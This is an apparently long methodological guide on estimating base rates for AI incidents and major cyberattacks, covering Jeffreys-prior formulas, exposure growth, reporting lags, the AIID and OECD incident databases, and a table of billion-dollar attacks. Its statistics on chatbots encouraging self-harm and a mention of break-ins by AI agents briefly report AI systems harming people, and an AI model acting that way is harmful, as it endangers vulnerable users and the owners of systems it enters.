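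Clustering lowers the chance of an incident in a year about which the forecaster knows nothing else. It raises the chance right after an incident, when the campaign or flaw behind it may still be active, so a forecast made during a burst should be higher than the long-run figure.

### Growth in exposure

Calendar years are a poor measure of exposure if people use a technology much more each year. A forecaster can correct for this by setting next year's expected exposure to 1 and writing each past year's exposure as a fraction of it. The sum of these fractions replaces T in the formulas above.

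If use doubles every year, the last three years count as ½, ¼ and ⅛ of the coming year, for a total of 0.875 years. With no events in those three years, the Jeffreys formula gives a probability of 1 − (0.875/1.875)^½, or 32%, compared with 13% if every calendar year counts equally. With three events, it gives 93% instead of 63%. If use quadruples every year, the probability with no events in three years is 50%.

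A longer record helps little under such growth. With yearly doubling, all past years combined amount to less than one year at next year's level, so the Jeffreys estimate stays above 29% even if the record is long and contains no events.

This assumes that the risk per unit of use stays the same. If developers halve the risk per task each year while the number of tasks doubles, the two changes cancel, every past year counts in full, and the estimate returns to 13%. The weights should therefore reflect each past year's total risk relative to next year's, which depends on more than use. The frequency of recorded cyber events can rise or fall over time. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* finds that events involving privacy, identity, data breaches, and skimming and tampering became less frequent in its data.

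The forecast also depends on the unit used to measure exposure. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues could use the miles that companies must report to California's vehicle regulator. Few other uses of AI have such a record, so forecasters have to choose between users, tasks, computing power and revenue, which grow at different rates. Under Davidson's central assumptions, for example, the chance of AI that matches people at virtually any cognitive task by 2036 was 4% if each calendar year was a trial, 8% if he counted researchers' working years, and 15% if he counted computing power. Part of the last increase comes from a later assumed starting date.

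A forecaster who weights the years this way should not also extend the rising trend in the raw counts. Increased use is probably one reason the counts rose, so doing both would count that growth twice.

### Part-years and late reports

Part-years need no special treatment. Two events in the first nine months of a record are k = 2 and T = 0.75, and scaling them up to a full-year count would pretend to evidence that doesn't exist. If the forecast covers t years instead of one, the Jeffreys formula becomes:

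P(at least one event in t years) = 1 − (T/(T + t))^(k + ½)

After three years without an event, the chance of one in the next six months is 7.4%, slightly more than half the one-year chance. If the rate λ is known, the chance of at least one event in time t is 1 − exp(−λt).

Incidents in the most recent months are harder to count because reports lag behind events. Wheatley and colleagues measured the delay between data breaches at American businesses and their entry in a public database. For entries made in the second half of 2012, the average delay was 190 days. Half were entered within 49 days of the breach, but a tenth took longer than 570. A record that looks complete after two months may therefore still be missing many events.

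Insurers account for reporting delays with a run-off triangle, a table with a row for each period in which events happened and a column for each length of delay. The older rows are nearly full, so they show what share of events is usually reported after one quarter, two quarters and so on. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* uses this method to estimate how many breaches have happened but have not yet been reported, before looking for a trend.

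When the count is small, a simple way to correct for late reporting is to shorten the observation period. If only half the events from the last six months would normally be known by now, those six months count as three. A three-year record becomes 2.75 years, and the Jeffreys estimate of the one-year probability after no events rises from 13.4% to 14.4%. The correction is small here, but it can be large when exposure is growing quickly, because the most recent months, where reports are incomplete, also have the most use.

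### Forecasts that cover several years

Many published forecasts give one probability for a long period. If P is the probability of at least one event in T years and the rate is constant, then P = 1 − exp(−λT), and the annual rate is:

λ = −ln(1 − P)/T

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A 50% chance over five years gives λ = 0.139, which means a 13% chance in any one year. Dividing 50% by five would give only 10%. The error grows with P. A 95% chance over five years means 45% a year, but dividing by five would give 19%. The same formula converts the previous section's forecast of a 75% chance of an AI malfunction over seven years to about 18% a year.

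A constant rate is a strong assumption for a period of growth. If the rate doubles every year, a 50% chance over five years means about 2% in the first year and 30% in the last, compared with about 13% in every year if the rate were constant.

The conversion is also wrong when forecasters are unsure of the rate. For the empty three-year record, the Jeffreys formula gives 39% for the next five years, which converts back to 9% a year, but the same formula gives 13% for the first year. Each further quiet year would be evidence for a low rate, so the later years are less risky than the first. A one-year probability taken from a long-range forecast may therefore be too low, or it may be too high because the rate is growing. Asking for the one-year figure directly is better when possible.

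### Several reference classes

Forecasters usually have more than one plausible reference class, and the classes give different probabilities. The right way to combine these depends on whether they are alternative estimates of the same probability or cover separate ways the event could happen.

When an event can happen in several independent ways, its total rate is the sum of their rates. For example, if accidents cause it at a rate of 0.1 a year and attacks at a rate of 0.5 a year, the total rate is 0.6 a year, and the chance of at least one event in a year is 45%.

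If 0.1 and 0.5 are instead two estimates of the same rate, from two reference classes, the forecaster should average the probabilities they imply. These are 9.5% and 39%, so equal weights give 24%. Davidson then adjusts the weights by how well each estimate would have predicted the record. A rate of 0.1 gives a 74% chance of three years without an incident, and a rate of 0.5 gives a 22% chance. After three such years, the weights shift from 50:50 to about 77:23, and the combined forecast falls to 16%. This adjustment is valid only if neither estimate already uses the record.

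The first set of weights still depends on judgement. Davidson sets his by intuition and gets anything from 1% to 18% for the same event, depending on the weights and the other inputs. Two reference classes that share many past cases should also get less combined weight than two that don't overlap, because some of their agreement comes from counting the same cases.

Another method, suited to a narrow class within a broad one, takes a prior from the broad class and updates it with the narrow class's record. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* does this with six types of power source. The estimate for each source is a weighted average of the rate for its type and the rate in the source's own record, with more weight on that record as it grows.

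Suppose a broad class has a rate of 0.2 a year, and the forecaster treats it as five years of evidence, so a = 1 and b = 5. Three events in three years of the narrow record then give a rate of 4/8, or 0.5 a year, and a 38% chance for next year. With no events in those three years, the chance would be 11%. The forecaster chooses five years by judging how similar the two classes are. A forecaster who thinks the broad class is barely relevant could use one year instead, and should then reduce a to 0.2 to keep the prior rate the same.

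### When to reason from causes

Laplace applied his rule to 5,000 years of daily sunrises and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at about 1.8 million to one. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that people who understand why the sun rises have no reason to start from the ignorance the rule assumes. Their knowledge of the cause tells them far more than the count does.

Forecasters should also set aside a base rate when the cause of the past events has changed. If every past attack of some kind relied on one flaw that nearly everyone has since fixed, the old count is a poor guide to next year. Attacks can also become more common when a new tool lets many people do what only a few experts could do before. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects to using the rule for AI on these grounds, since improving technology should make some events more likely each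 year, whatever the record contains.

A causal story is easy to make up, and a detailed one tends to sound more probable than it is. Wheatley and colleagues recommend combining statistics on past events with models of how a system can fail. They draw on nuclear safety, where engineers have long built such models, and caution against expecting the models to give the absolute level of risk.

The models are more reliable for comparing years than for estimating a rate without a base rate. Suppose the record gives a rate of 0.4 incidents a year, or a 33% chance of at least one. The forecaster expects twice as many attempts next year and thinks better defences will cut the success rate per attempt by a quarter. The incident rate then rises by a factor of 1.5 to 0.6, and the chance rises to 45%. If a model overstates the success rate by the same factor in both years, the error cancels in the ratio,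 but it would remain in a forecast that simply multiplied attempts by the success rate. Stating the factor separately also lets others challenge it without rejecting the base rate.

Near misses let forecasters use causal knowledge when the record has few events or none. Wheatley and colleagues describe how nuclear industry analysts estimate the probability that a near miss would have become an accident. Their example is the Fukushima Daini power station, which the 2011 tsunami hit along with nearby Fukushima Daiichi. Daini avoided a complete blackout because it happened to keep one external power line. A simple count would record no accident at Daini, although the plant came close to one.

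If a three-year record contains no events but four near misses, each of which had a 10% chance of becoming an event, the expected number of events over those years is 0.4. That is a rate of 0.13 a year, or about a 12% chance of at least one event in a year. This is close to the 13% from the Jeffreys prior, but it is based on four cases that other people can examine. If someone shows that a repair has since removed the cause of two of them, the forecaster can exclude those two, which lowers the chance to 6%.

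## What AI incident databases count and what they miss

Calculating a base rate requires a count of past events, but the counts in public databases of AI incidents differ widely. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues compared two of the best-known databases. The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held 9,218. It also held 5,312 hazards, the OECD's term for events that could plausibly lead to an incident but have not yet caused harm.

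### How the records are made

AIID depends on volunteers, and anyone can submit a news article, court filing, academic paper or social media post about an alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. Human editors then decide what belongs in the database and try to give each event one entry. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read rather than searching systematically, so AIID's coverage depends heavily on the reading habits of a small group.

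The OECD's monitor is automated, and the OECD does not independently verify the news articles it uses. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the events that mention AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. A small model discards whatever seems unrelated, and a larger one checks the rest. The models also classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. A model then compares the event's summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges any that match.

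The monitor has used this method since November 2024. Before then it used older machine-learning techniques, and the OECD is still relabelling the earlier entries. A jump or fall in the count around that date may therefore come from the change of method. The methodology page gives the usual number of new entries as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

A third record, AIAAIC, stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. A controversy need not involve any harm, so forecasters shouldn't add AIAAIC's total to AIID's or use one to extend the other.

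The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from AIID and uses a language model to label them with the categories of MIT's AI Risk Repository. The labels make it easier to find, say, every AIID incident of malicious use, and Abraham and colleagues used labels of this kind to select incidents for their study. Because both sources contain the same incidents, forecasters should count a rise that appears in both as one piece of evidence.

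### Why one total is six times the other

The OECD's monitor has more entries than AIID partly because it draws on far more news. It also counts some events several times. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. A death, the family's lawsuit and the settlement could each produce an entry. The definitions alone would give AIID more entries, because AIID includes near harm while an OECD incident requires actual harm.

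In a study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 85 matching entries for 2024 and 2025 in the OECD's monitor and 14 in AIID, again about six to one. After they removed duplicates and composite stories (articles about a general pattern) from the OECD entries, only four individual cases remained. AIID's 14 entries included eight individual cases. The two searches differed somewhat, and one topic can't show how much of the overall gap comes from duplicates. Still, the larger database had fewer distinct cases, so its size is no evidence that it is more complete.

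A sample of 17 consecutive entries from 12 to 14 September 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contains nine incidents and eight hazards. Two of the 17 entries cover the same news, that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development. The hazards are speeches, interviews, proposals, a study and a product launch. None is a near miss, the kind of hazard that would help a forecaster most. One of the incidents combines several break-ins by AI agents with a general warning about cyber threats. Anyone counting major cyberattacks would have to discard that entry or risk counting the same break-ins twice.

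Both databases have grown since spring. The monitor's total, including hazards, rose from 14,530 to about 17,629 by 14 September. But a copy of the OECD page with entries up to 16 September showed about 17,048, which is 581 fewer. Merging or relabelling old entries could explain the drop. If a forecasting question resolved on this total, the answer could depend on the day someone checked it.

In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the front page of the AI Incident Database was 1828. This is a serial number, so the actual count may be slightly lower.

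### Why a count is not a risk

For any one kind of harm, the expected number of entries is:

entries = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of those events that enter the record

In the self-harm study, Mengesha and colleagues also estimated the first two factors. They started with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that percentage to American users of all chatbots, then used OpenAI's published test results to estimate how often the chatbot responded badly.

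By their estimate, people had about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Use therefore tripled, while the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. The sixfold rise in AIID's entries breaks down as follows:

6 = 3 (use) × 0.56 (harm per use) × 3.6 (entries per harmful conversation)

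By this estimate, each conversation had become safer, although someone who looked only at the entries would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous. The last factor is rough because there are so few entries. If only individual cases count, AIID's figure rose from two to six, and the last factor is 1.8.

The other two factors are also uncertain because they rest on one company's data, extended to all its competitors. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the estimates of use. They found a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen, and a 10% probability that harm per use had risen. The remaining 32% was too close to call.

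The share of events that enter a record is usually the hardest factor to estimate. Before any public report can exist, someone has to detect the event, recognise it and disclose it. Mengesha and colleagues list three more steps: someone has to keep a record of the harm, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If 80% of events pass each of the six steps, 26% reach the database. If half pass each step, fewer than 2% do. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral will probably reach the database, but a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes probably won't.

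AI-enabled cyberattacks are hard to count because attackers don't disclose how often they use AI, and failed attacks mostly go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to apply their method to cyberattacks and concluded that the available data could not show even the direction of change.

Dividing incidents by all news about AI doesn't reliably correct for press attention, because AI news also includes product launches and company results. A boom in AI stocks would lower the proportion without making anyone safer. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, even though they seem to get more attention. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) has the same limitation. It sorts the entries into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which measures press interest.

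Databases can also influence the news they collect. Abraham and colleagues describe a 2026 AIID blog post that called fraud with deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio) "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline saying that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

### A test against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where AIID can be checked against a better record. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state within ten days and their total miles driven each year. Abraham and colleagues used these reports to test an idea from public health, where officials often have to judge an outbreak's phase before the data are complete.

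They defined six phases for a type of AI harm: no evidenced occurrence, rare, expanding rapidly, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. A widespread harm may reach the last phase if controls work well. They tested whether statistical models could identify the right phase from AIID's data alone.

AIID recorded 75 incidents with self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, and 565 news reports about them. It recorded no incidents in 73 of the 128 months (57%). The average reporting delay was 170 days. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average.

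The models failed the test. From 2019 on, AIID recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12. Shifting AIID's series by two months, to allow for late reports, raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The rules for assigning phases, applied to each series separately, gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The models also detected five shifts in the level of incidents in the state's data and three in AIID's, but only two of the dates matched.

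These exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from 85 months of data, while the dates given for the comparison, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74 months.

The two records also count different things. California's includes minor bumps that no newspaper would report, while AIID's includes some incidents from outside California and some involving Teslas that a person was supervising. The weak correlation shows that AIID is a poor guide to the total number of collisions, but not that it misses fatal crashes, which get far more coverage. AIID may be a considerably better guide to major events than these results suggest.

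The mileage data gave a less certain result. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of AIID incidents per month was almost flat, while the number per million miles fell slightly. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing use, rather than growing danger, explains the incidents. But if the rate per mile had been constant, chance would still produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time.

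They then read the incident reports without the models, using their own knowledge of the industry, and identified three turning points: the first incident with a Waymo car in February 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise by June 2022, and Cruise's exit after an accident in October 2023. The shifts in the state's data closest to the last two were in December 2021 and August 2023. Abraham and colleagues conclude that models can't determine the phase of a risk on their own, but that informed people can with the models' help. The second claim has less support because they already knew what had happened to Waymo and Cruise, which made their task much easier than judging a risk whose future is unknown.

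Abraham and colleagues also report that the variance of their data was 12 to 14 times the mean, which would indicate extreme clustering. That ratio probably describes news reports, which arrive in bursts after a dramatic crash. It can't describe monthly counts of self-driving incidents, because with an average of 0.6 and a maximum of four, their ratio can't exceed 3.4. The figure of 1.2 in the previous section is much more plausible for those counts. A forecaster who counted articles as events would greatly overestimate how much incidents cluster.

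There is no mandatory record of deepfake incidents. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 of them and had to estimate deepfake use from the popularity of eight programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. After they adjusted for use and public attention, the level of incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, while the raw counts did not surge until 2023. The finding held when they varied their assumptions, but they had no data outside the database to check it against.

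### Late entries

The 170-day average for self-driving cars measures the time until a press report appears. Adding the incident to AIID can then take much longer. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes the 148 incidents that he and his colleagues added between May and July 2026. He warns that the clusters among them partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, after seeing reports of fake election videos in Kosovo, he searched the local press for earlier cases, which produced a large group of entries from one small country.

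Of the first 119 entries in his list with an incident date, 41 were for incidents in the same three months, 31 for incidents earlier in 2026, 37 for 2025 and ten for before that. Only about a third of the incidents were new, so the number of entries in a quarter is a poor guide to the number of incidents in it.

Editors have also been adding entries faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025, or about 34 a month. The rate was about 36 a month over the next six months, 49 from May to July 2026, and 60 from August to mid-November. Some of this 78% increase over about a year may reflect a rise in incidents, but some comes from editors working through old material.

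Reporting delays also vary with the kind of harm, so a single correction for the whole database would be wrong for most of the incidents in it. The median delay for deepfake reports since 2021 was one day, compared with about 17 for self-driving cars. The curve fitted to self-driving incidents implies that a forecaster who counted a year's incidents on 31 December would find press reports for about 77% of those that would eventually have one. The share would probably be much higher for deepfakes. The 77% may be too low, because the fitted curve implies an average delay of about 490 days, while the observed average was 170.

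### Forecasting the database

At a forecasting hackathon in 2025, a team tried to predict AIID's annual totals up to 2030. They mainly used a Poisson regression, which fits a growth curve to yearly counts. They let the growth rate change in 2021, gave recent years more weight, and kept the first forecast year from falling below the last observed one. For 2025, they scaled up the incidents already in the database, based on the share of the final total that earlier years had reached by the same month.

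The model's test forecasts covered 2022, 2023 and 2024, each made from data for earlier years. The table also includes the forecast for 2025 and the later totals that Stanford HAI (2026) took from AIID.

| Year | Forecast | Total in the team's data | Later total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | 233 |
| 2025 | 302 | | 362 |

All three test forecasts were too low, by 7%, 19% and 5%. The model's average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple baseline that multiplied the average of the previous three years by recent growth. But the baseline was closer in two of the three years, and the model's average error was lower because its forecast for 2024 was much more accurate.

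The tests were also easier than real forecasting because they used the database as it stood in 2025, after editors had added many late entries for the earlier years. A forecaster at the end of 2022 would have had an incomplete count for that year.

The team reported that their 90% intervals contained the true total in all three years. But they had chosen the interval width using those same years, after a narrower setting missed the 2023 total, so this was not an independent test. Even an independent test on three years would be weak, because intervals that are right only 70% of the time would still contain all three totals about a third of the time.

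Uncertainty should grow with distance, but relative to the forecast, the interval is narrower for five years ahead than for one. In the one-year tests, the average interval was about 1.7 times as wide as the forecast. The 2030 interval runs from about 1,250 to 2,500 around a median of 1,902, so it is only about 0.7 times as wide as the median.

Nearly all of the predicted increase comes from assuming that the total keeps growing at about the same rate. The medians rise by 43% to 45% a year, from 302 in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030. If the total grew by 30% a year instead, it would reach about 1,120 in 2030, below the bottom of the interval.

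The team's main claim was that incidents would increase 6 to 11 times by 2030. They got this by dividing the ends of the 2030 interval by 215, which they described as the 2025 figure. But 215 was the total for 2024, and their median for 2025 was 302. Dividing by 302 instead gives an increase of 4 to 8 times.

In January 2026, Cybernews researchers counted 346 incidents for 2025 in AIID, according to Voice&Data. Stanford HAI's figure is 362. Both could be right, because AIID keeps adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). Atherton's list alone has 37 more incidents from 2025. If Stanford HAI took its figure before May 2026, those would have brought AIID's total for 2025 to about 400 by August.

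The forecast of 302 was therefore too low by 13% on the first count, 17% on the second and about 24% on the third. That makes four low forecasts in a row, which would happen one time in 16 if the model were equally likely to forecast too high or too low. In the three test years, the true total was on average 12% above the forecast, so the team could have corrected for this by raising 302 by 12%, to about 340.

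The forecasts for particular kinds of incident seem to have been worse. The team expected 76 incidents of malicious use in 2025, a category that includes fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks. Cybernews counted 132 cases of fraud alone. The two may have defined the categories differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total, so a forecast can be close on the total and still be far off for one kind of incident.

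It is too early to judge the forecast of 438 incidents for 2026. AIID assigned 467 new incident numbers between the end of January and mid-November, but only about 60% of the dated incidents in Atherton's list happened in 2026. If that share held for all 467, about 280 of them would be from 2026, and more will be added as editors work through the backlog.

### What a forecaster can use the records for

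The AI Incident Database compares itself to aviation databases, where voluntary reports from pilots have a similar limitation. Twenty reports about one confusing runway sign can show how crews misread it and how to prevent the mistake, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many other crews misread the sign and didn't report it.

AI incident records are good for finding out how things go wrong. They can also prove that a type of event has happened at least once, so a forecaster no longer needs a prior that allows for it being impossible. Question writers can also test draft resolution criteria on the recorded cases before anyone makes a forecast.

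For a base rate, the databases work best as lists of candidate cases. A forecaster can search them, read each case, and count those that meet the question's criteria. That means merging entries from the same campaign, excluding composite stories, and using the date of the event instead of the date of entry. AIID is the better starting point because people edit it, and the OECD's monitor is useful for finding cases that AIID lacks. There are also more specialised lists, such as the Agent Incident Registry and a ledger of AI-assisted attacks.

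Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound, because so many harms go unreported. This is likely true for common, private harms such as bad advice from a chatbot, but less likely for rare events that attract heavy coverage. One major cyberattack could produce a dozen entries in the OECD's monitor over several months, so the raw count of such events could well be too high.

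Comparing two databases can also help estimate how many cases both have missed. Epidemiologists use a method called capture-recapture, which multiplies the number of cases in one list by the number in the other and divides by the number in both. If AIID had eight qualifying cases, the OECD's monitor had six, and four were in both, the estimated total would be 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The two lists would contain ten distinct cases, so about two would be missing from both. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but these two draw heavily on the same newspapers. Both will probably miss any case that no journalist covered, so the true total is likely to be above 12.

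## How often major cyberattacks happen

Cyberattacks have a longer and fuller record than AI incidents. Forecasters need that record because they start from the number of major attacks of any kind to estimate how many will involve AI. But the counts vary even more than those in the AI databases. For 2025, a British monitoring body that looks for events costing the country's economy at least £100 million graded two. The FBI, which accepts reports of any online crime, received more than a million complaints.

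### What the records count

Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That is growth of about 27% a year. ASIS International (2026) puts the 2015 total at $1 billion.

Most of this money was lost to fraud that didn't involve hacking. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) attributes 85% of the 2025 losses to fraud, and IC3 lists investment scams as the costliest type, at $8.6 billion. By contrast, IC3 (2026) received only 3,611 complaints about ransomware, malicious software that locks victims' files until they pay. CyberScoop (2026) puts the reported ransomware losses at $32.3 million, about 1% of the estimated cost of that year's attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. A forecaster who raised the rate of major attacks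 by 27% a year to match the growth in the FBI's total would mostly be extrapolating from scams.

About 256,000 complaints in 2024 involved an actual loss, and the average loss among them was about $65,000. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) gives $19,372 for the average victim, which is the total loss divided by all of the nearly 860,000 complaints, including those without a loss.

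The think tank CSIS's timeline, *Significant Cyber Incidents*, is much more selective. It covers attacks on government agencies, defence companies and technology companies regardless of loss, as well as economic crimes with losses of more than $1 million. In a 2016 copy of *Significant Cyber Incidents Since 2006*, CSIS acknowledged that "significance is in the eye of the beholder". By May 2025, *Significant Cyber Incidents Since 2006* (2025) focused instead on state actions, espionage, and attacks with losses above $1 million.

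The CSIS timeline has 57 entries dated 2025, and only four of them state a loss above $1 million. Some of the others describe arrests or give a country's total for the previous year. An entry's date can also be later than the attack. CSIS lists an April 2025 attack on a Norwegian dam under August, when Norway blamed Russia for it. The number of entries also depends on how many small cases the editors include. They added 13 for September 2026, compared with about five a month earlier that year. One of the 13 concerns the email addresses of members of a Tokyo metro loyalty programme.

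Academic databases have more consistent rules. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, from a European research project on politically relevant attacks, contains 3,416 incidents that started between 2000 and 2024. It dates each incident by its start, which is the right date for calculating a base rate. EuRepoC also counts operations and targets separately. Its *Between Solidarity and Subsidiarity* (2026) reports that operations against organisations in the European Union fell slightly in 2025 while the number of affected targets rose. Two forecasters using the same data could therefore disagree about the direction of the trend, depending on which they counted.

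The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database* is broader, with 13,327 events from 2014 to 2023. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, recorded 4,875 incidents in one year. EUISS's *Cyber resilience before accession* (2026) reports that about 80% of those were ideologically motivated. Such attacks can be minor, like the brief ones on Belgian telecom and health websites that CSIS lists for November 2025.

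The data on the two British events come from the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a nonprofit that grades events on a scale similar to those for hurricanes, based on the financial loss in the UK and the number of organisations that lost at least £1,000. According to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*, Category 1 starts at £100 million in losses. IT Brew (2025) reports that Category 5 requires losses above £5 billion and more than 136,000 affected organisations.

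| Record | Number of entries | Period |
|---|---|---|
| IC3 | over 1 million complaints | 2025 |
| ENISA, cited by EUISS | 4,875 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| University of Maryland | about 1,330 a year | 2014 to 2023 |
| EuRepoC | about 137 a year | 2000 to 2024 |
| CSIS | 57 | 2025 |
| Cyber Monitoring Centre | 2 | 2025 |

Only the last of these records has a financial threshold high enough to define a major attack, and it covers one country for one year. To estimate a worldwide rate, a forecaster has to compile a list of major attacks from separate loss estimates.

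### Attacks that cost more than $1 billion

At least seven attacks in the ten years to September 2026 have published loss estimates above $1 billion. As far as public accounts show, none of them depended on AI. The period ends just before the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

Three of the seven happened in 2017. WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself, and the risk-modelling company Cyence estimated that its cost could reach $4 billion. NotPetya, which the Russian military aimed at Ukraine, spread to multinational companies such as the shipping line Maersk. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the White House had assessed the damage at $10 billion. The third was the theft of personal data from the credit bureau Equifax, which reported the cost in its own accounts.

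Two more major attacks followed in 2024. Ransomware shut down Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, reported the cost in its accounts. Another attack disabled the software that CDK Global supplies to car dealers. Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the dealers' losses.

| Date | Attack | Estimated loss | Source | Main uncertainty |
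|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | WannaCry | up to $4 billion | Cyence | An early model; other estimates were in the hundreds of millions |
| June 2017 | NotPetya | $10 billion | White House | A rough figure without a published method |
| May to July 2017 | Equifax | about $1.4 billion | Company accounts | About half is for legal claims |
| February 2024 | Change Healthcare | about $3.1 billion | UnitedHealth accounts | Covers 2024 only and omits most losses at hospitals and pharmacies |
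| June 2024 | CDK Global | about $1 billion | Anderson Economic Group | A model of dealers' losses, barely above the threshold |
| February 2025 | Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange | $1.5 billion | CSIS | Depends on the price of the stolen currency that day |
| August 2025 | Jaguar Land Rover | £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) | Cyber Monitoring Centre | Modelled range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion; UK losses only |

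The list leaves out the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which was not an attack. It also leaves out espionage, because nobody has a good way to estimate the financial cost of stolen secrets. The Chinese group Salt Typhoon got into at least eight American telecom companies, according to CSIS, and most people would call that a major attack. Espionage would need a separate question with a non-financial threshold.

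The Jaguar Land Rover estimate shows how much these figures rest on assumptions. The Cyber Monitoring Centre calculated that each week without production cost the company's British factories £108 million. Production stopped for about five weeks, which cost £540 million. The Centre published its estimate in October, so it had to assume how output would recover, and it assumed a straight line from 8 October to early January. If output started near zero, the recovery period adds roughly £690 million, more than the shutdown itself. A full recovery by mid-November would have cut that to about £290 million. The rest of the estimate covers repairs, suppliers and dealers.

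Jaguar Land Rover's direct losses were a little over $260 million, according to Head Topics' *UK Cyber Chief Warns of AI-Powered Attacks on Critical Infrastructure by 2028*, or about a tenth of the Centre's estimate for the whole economy. If a question about 2027 sets a $1 billion threshold but doesn't specify whose losses count, a similar attack could resolve it as yes or no.

The list also depends on which kinds of cost are counted. The Centre excludes fines, liability and apology payments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*. Under those rules, Equifax would probably drop off the list. Counting apology payments could add the South Korean retailer Coupang, which offered customers vouchers with a face value of almost $1.2 billion after a breach in 2025. Many customers will never use the vouchers, so the actual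 cost is likely to be lower.

Some losses also come to light years later. In August 2025 the blockchain analysis company Arkham reported that someone had taken bitcoin worth about $3.5 billion from LuBian, a Chinese mining business, in December 2020. If Arkham is right, this was the largest or second-largest cryptocurrency theft by value, depending on the size of any theft since. It would also have been absent from every list of major attacks for almost five years. The table omits it because neither LuBian nor the thief had confirmed it when Arkham published.

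Changes in how organisations measure losses may soon affect the count of major attacks. Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* (2026) reports that a team of four to six people worked full time for more than a month on the Jaguar Land Rover estimate. Few attacks elsewhere are studied that closely, so some with large losses spread among suppliers probably never receive a total. The Centre plans to start grading American events in 2027, so the number of attacks with estimated losses above $1 billion could rise even if attackers do no more damage than in 2026.

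### From the list to a yearly rate

Seven attacks in ten years is a rate of 0.7 a year, which gives a 50% chance of at least one attack in a year under a Poisson model. With a Jeffreys prior, the chance is 51%.

The Jeffreys estimate ranges from 41% to 60%, depending on which doubtful cases are counted. It is 41% if the list drops to five attacks by excluding WannaCry and CDK Global, the two most likely to have cost less than $1 billion. Keeping all seven and adding Coupang and LuBian raises it to 60%.

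Clustering lowers the estimate. If each year runs from October to September, the counts are 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 and 0, so only three of the ten years had an attack on the list. The variance is 1.9 times the mean, and a negative binomial distribution fitted to these counts gives a 39% chance of at least one attack in a year. A shared exploit explains part of the clustering. WannaCry and NotPetya came less than seven weeks apart, and both used an exploit that hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency.

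A possible upward trend would instead raise the estimate. The last three years contain four of the seven attacks, and the Jeffreys estimate from those years alone is 73%. But if the rate had been constant, at least four of the seven would still fall in those years by chance about 13% of the time. The forecaster would also be choosing the three-year period after seeing when the attacks happened, which further weakens the evidence for a trend.

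A reasonable estimate for the chance of at least one cyberattack costing more than $1 billion is about 50% a year, though anything from 40% to 70% is defensible. This estimate covers attacks anywhere in the world, by any method. It should be lower if the question requires AI to play a material part or is limited to a single country.

### Heavy tails

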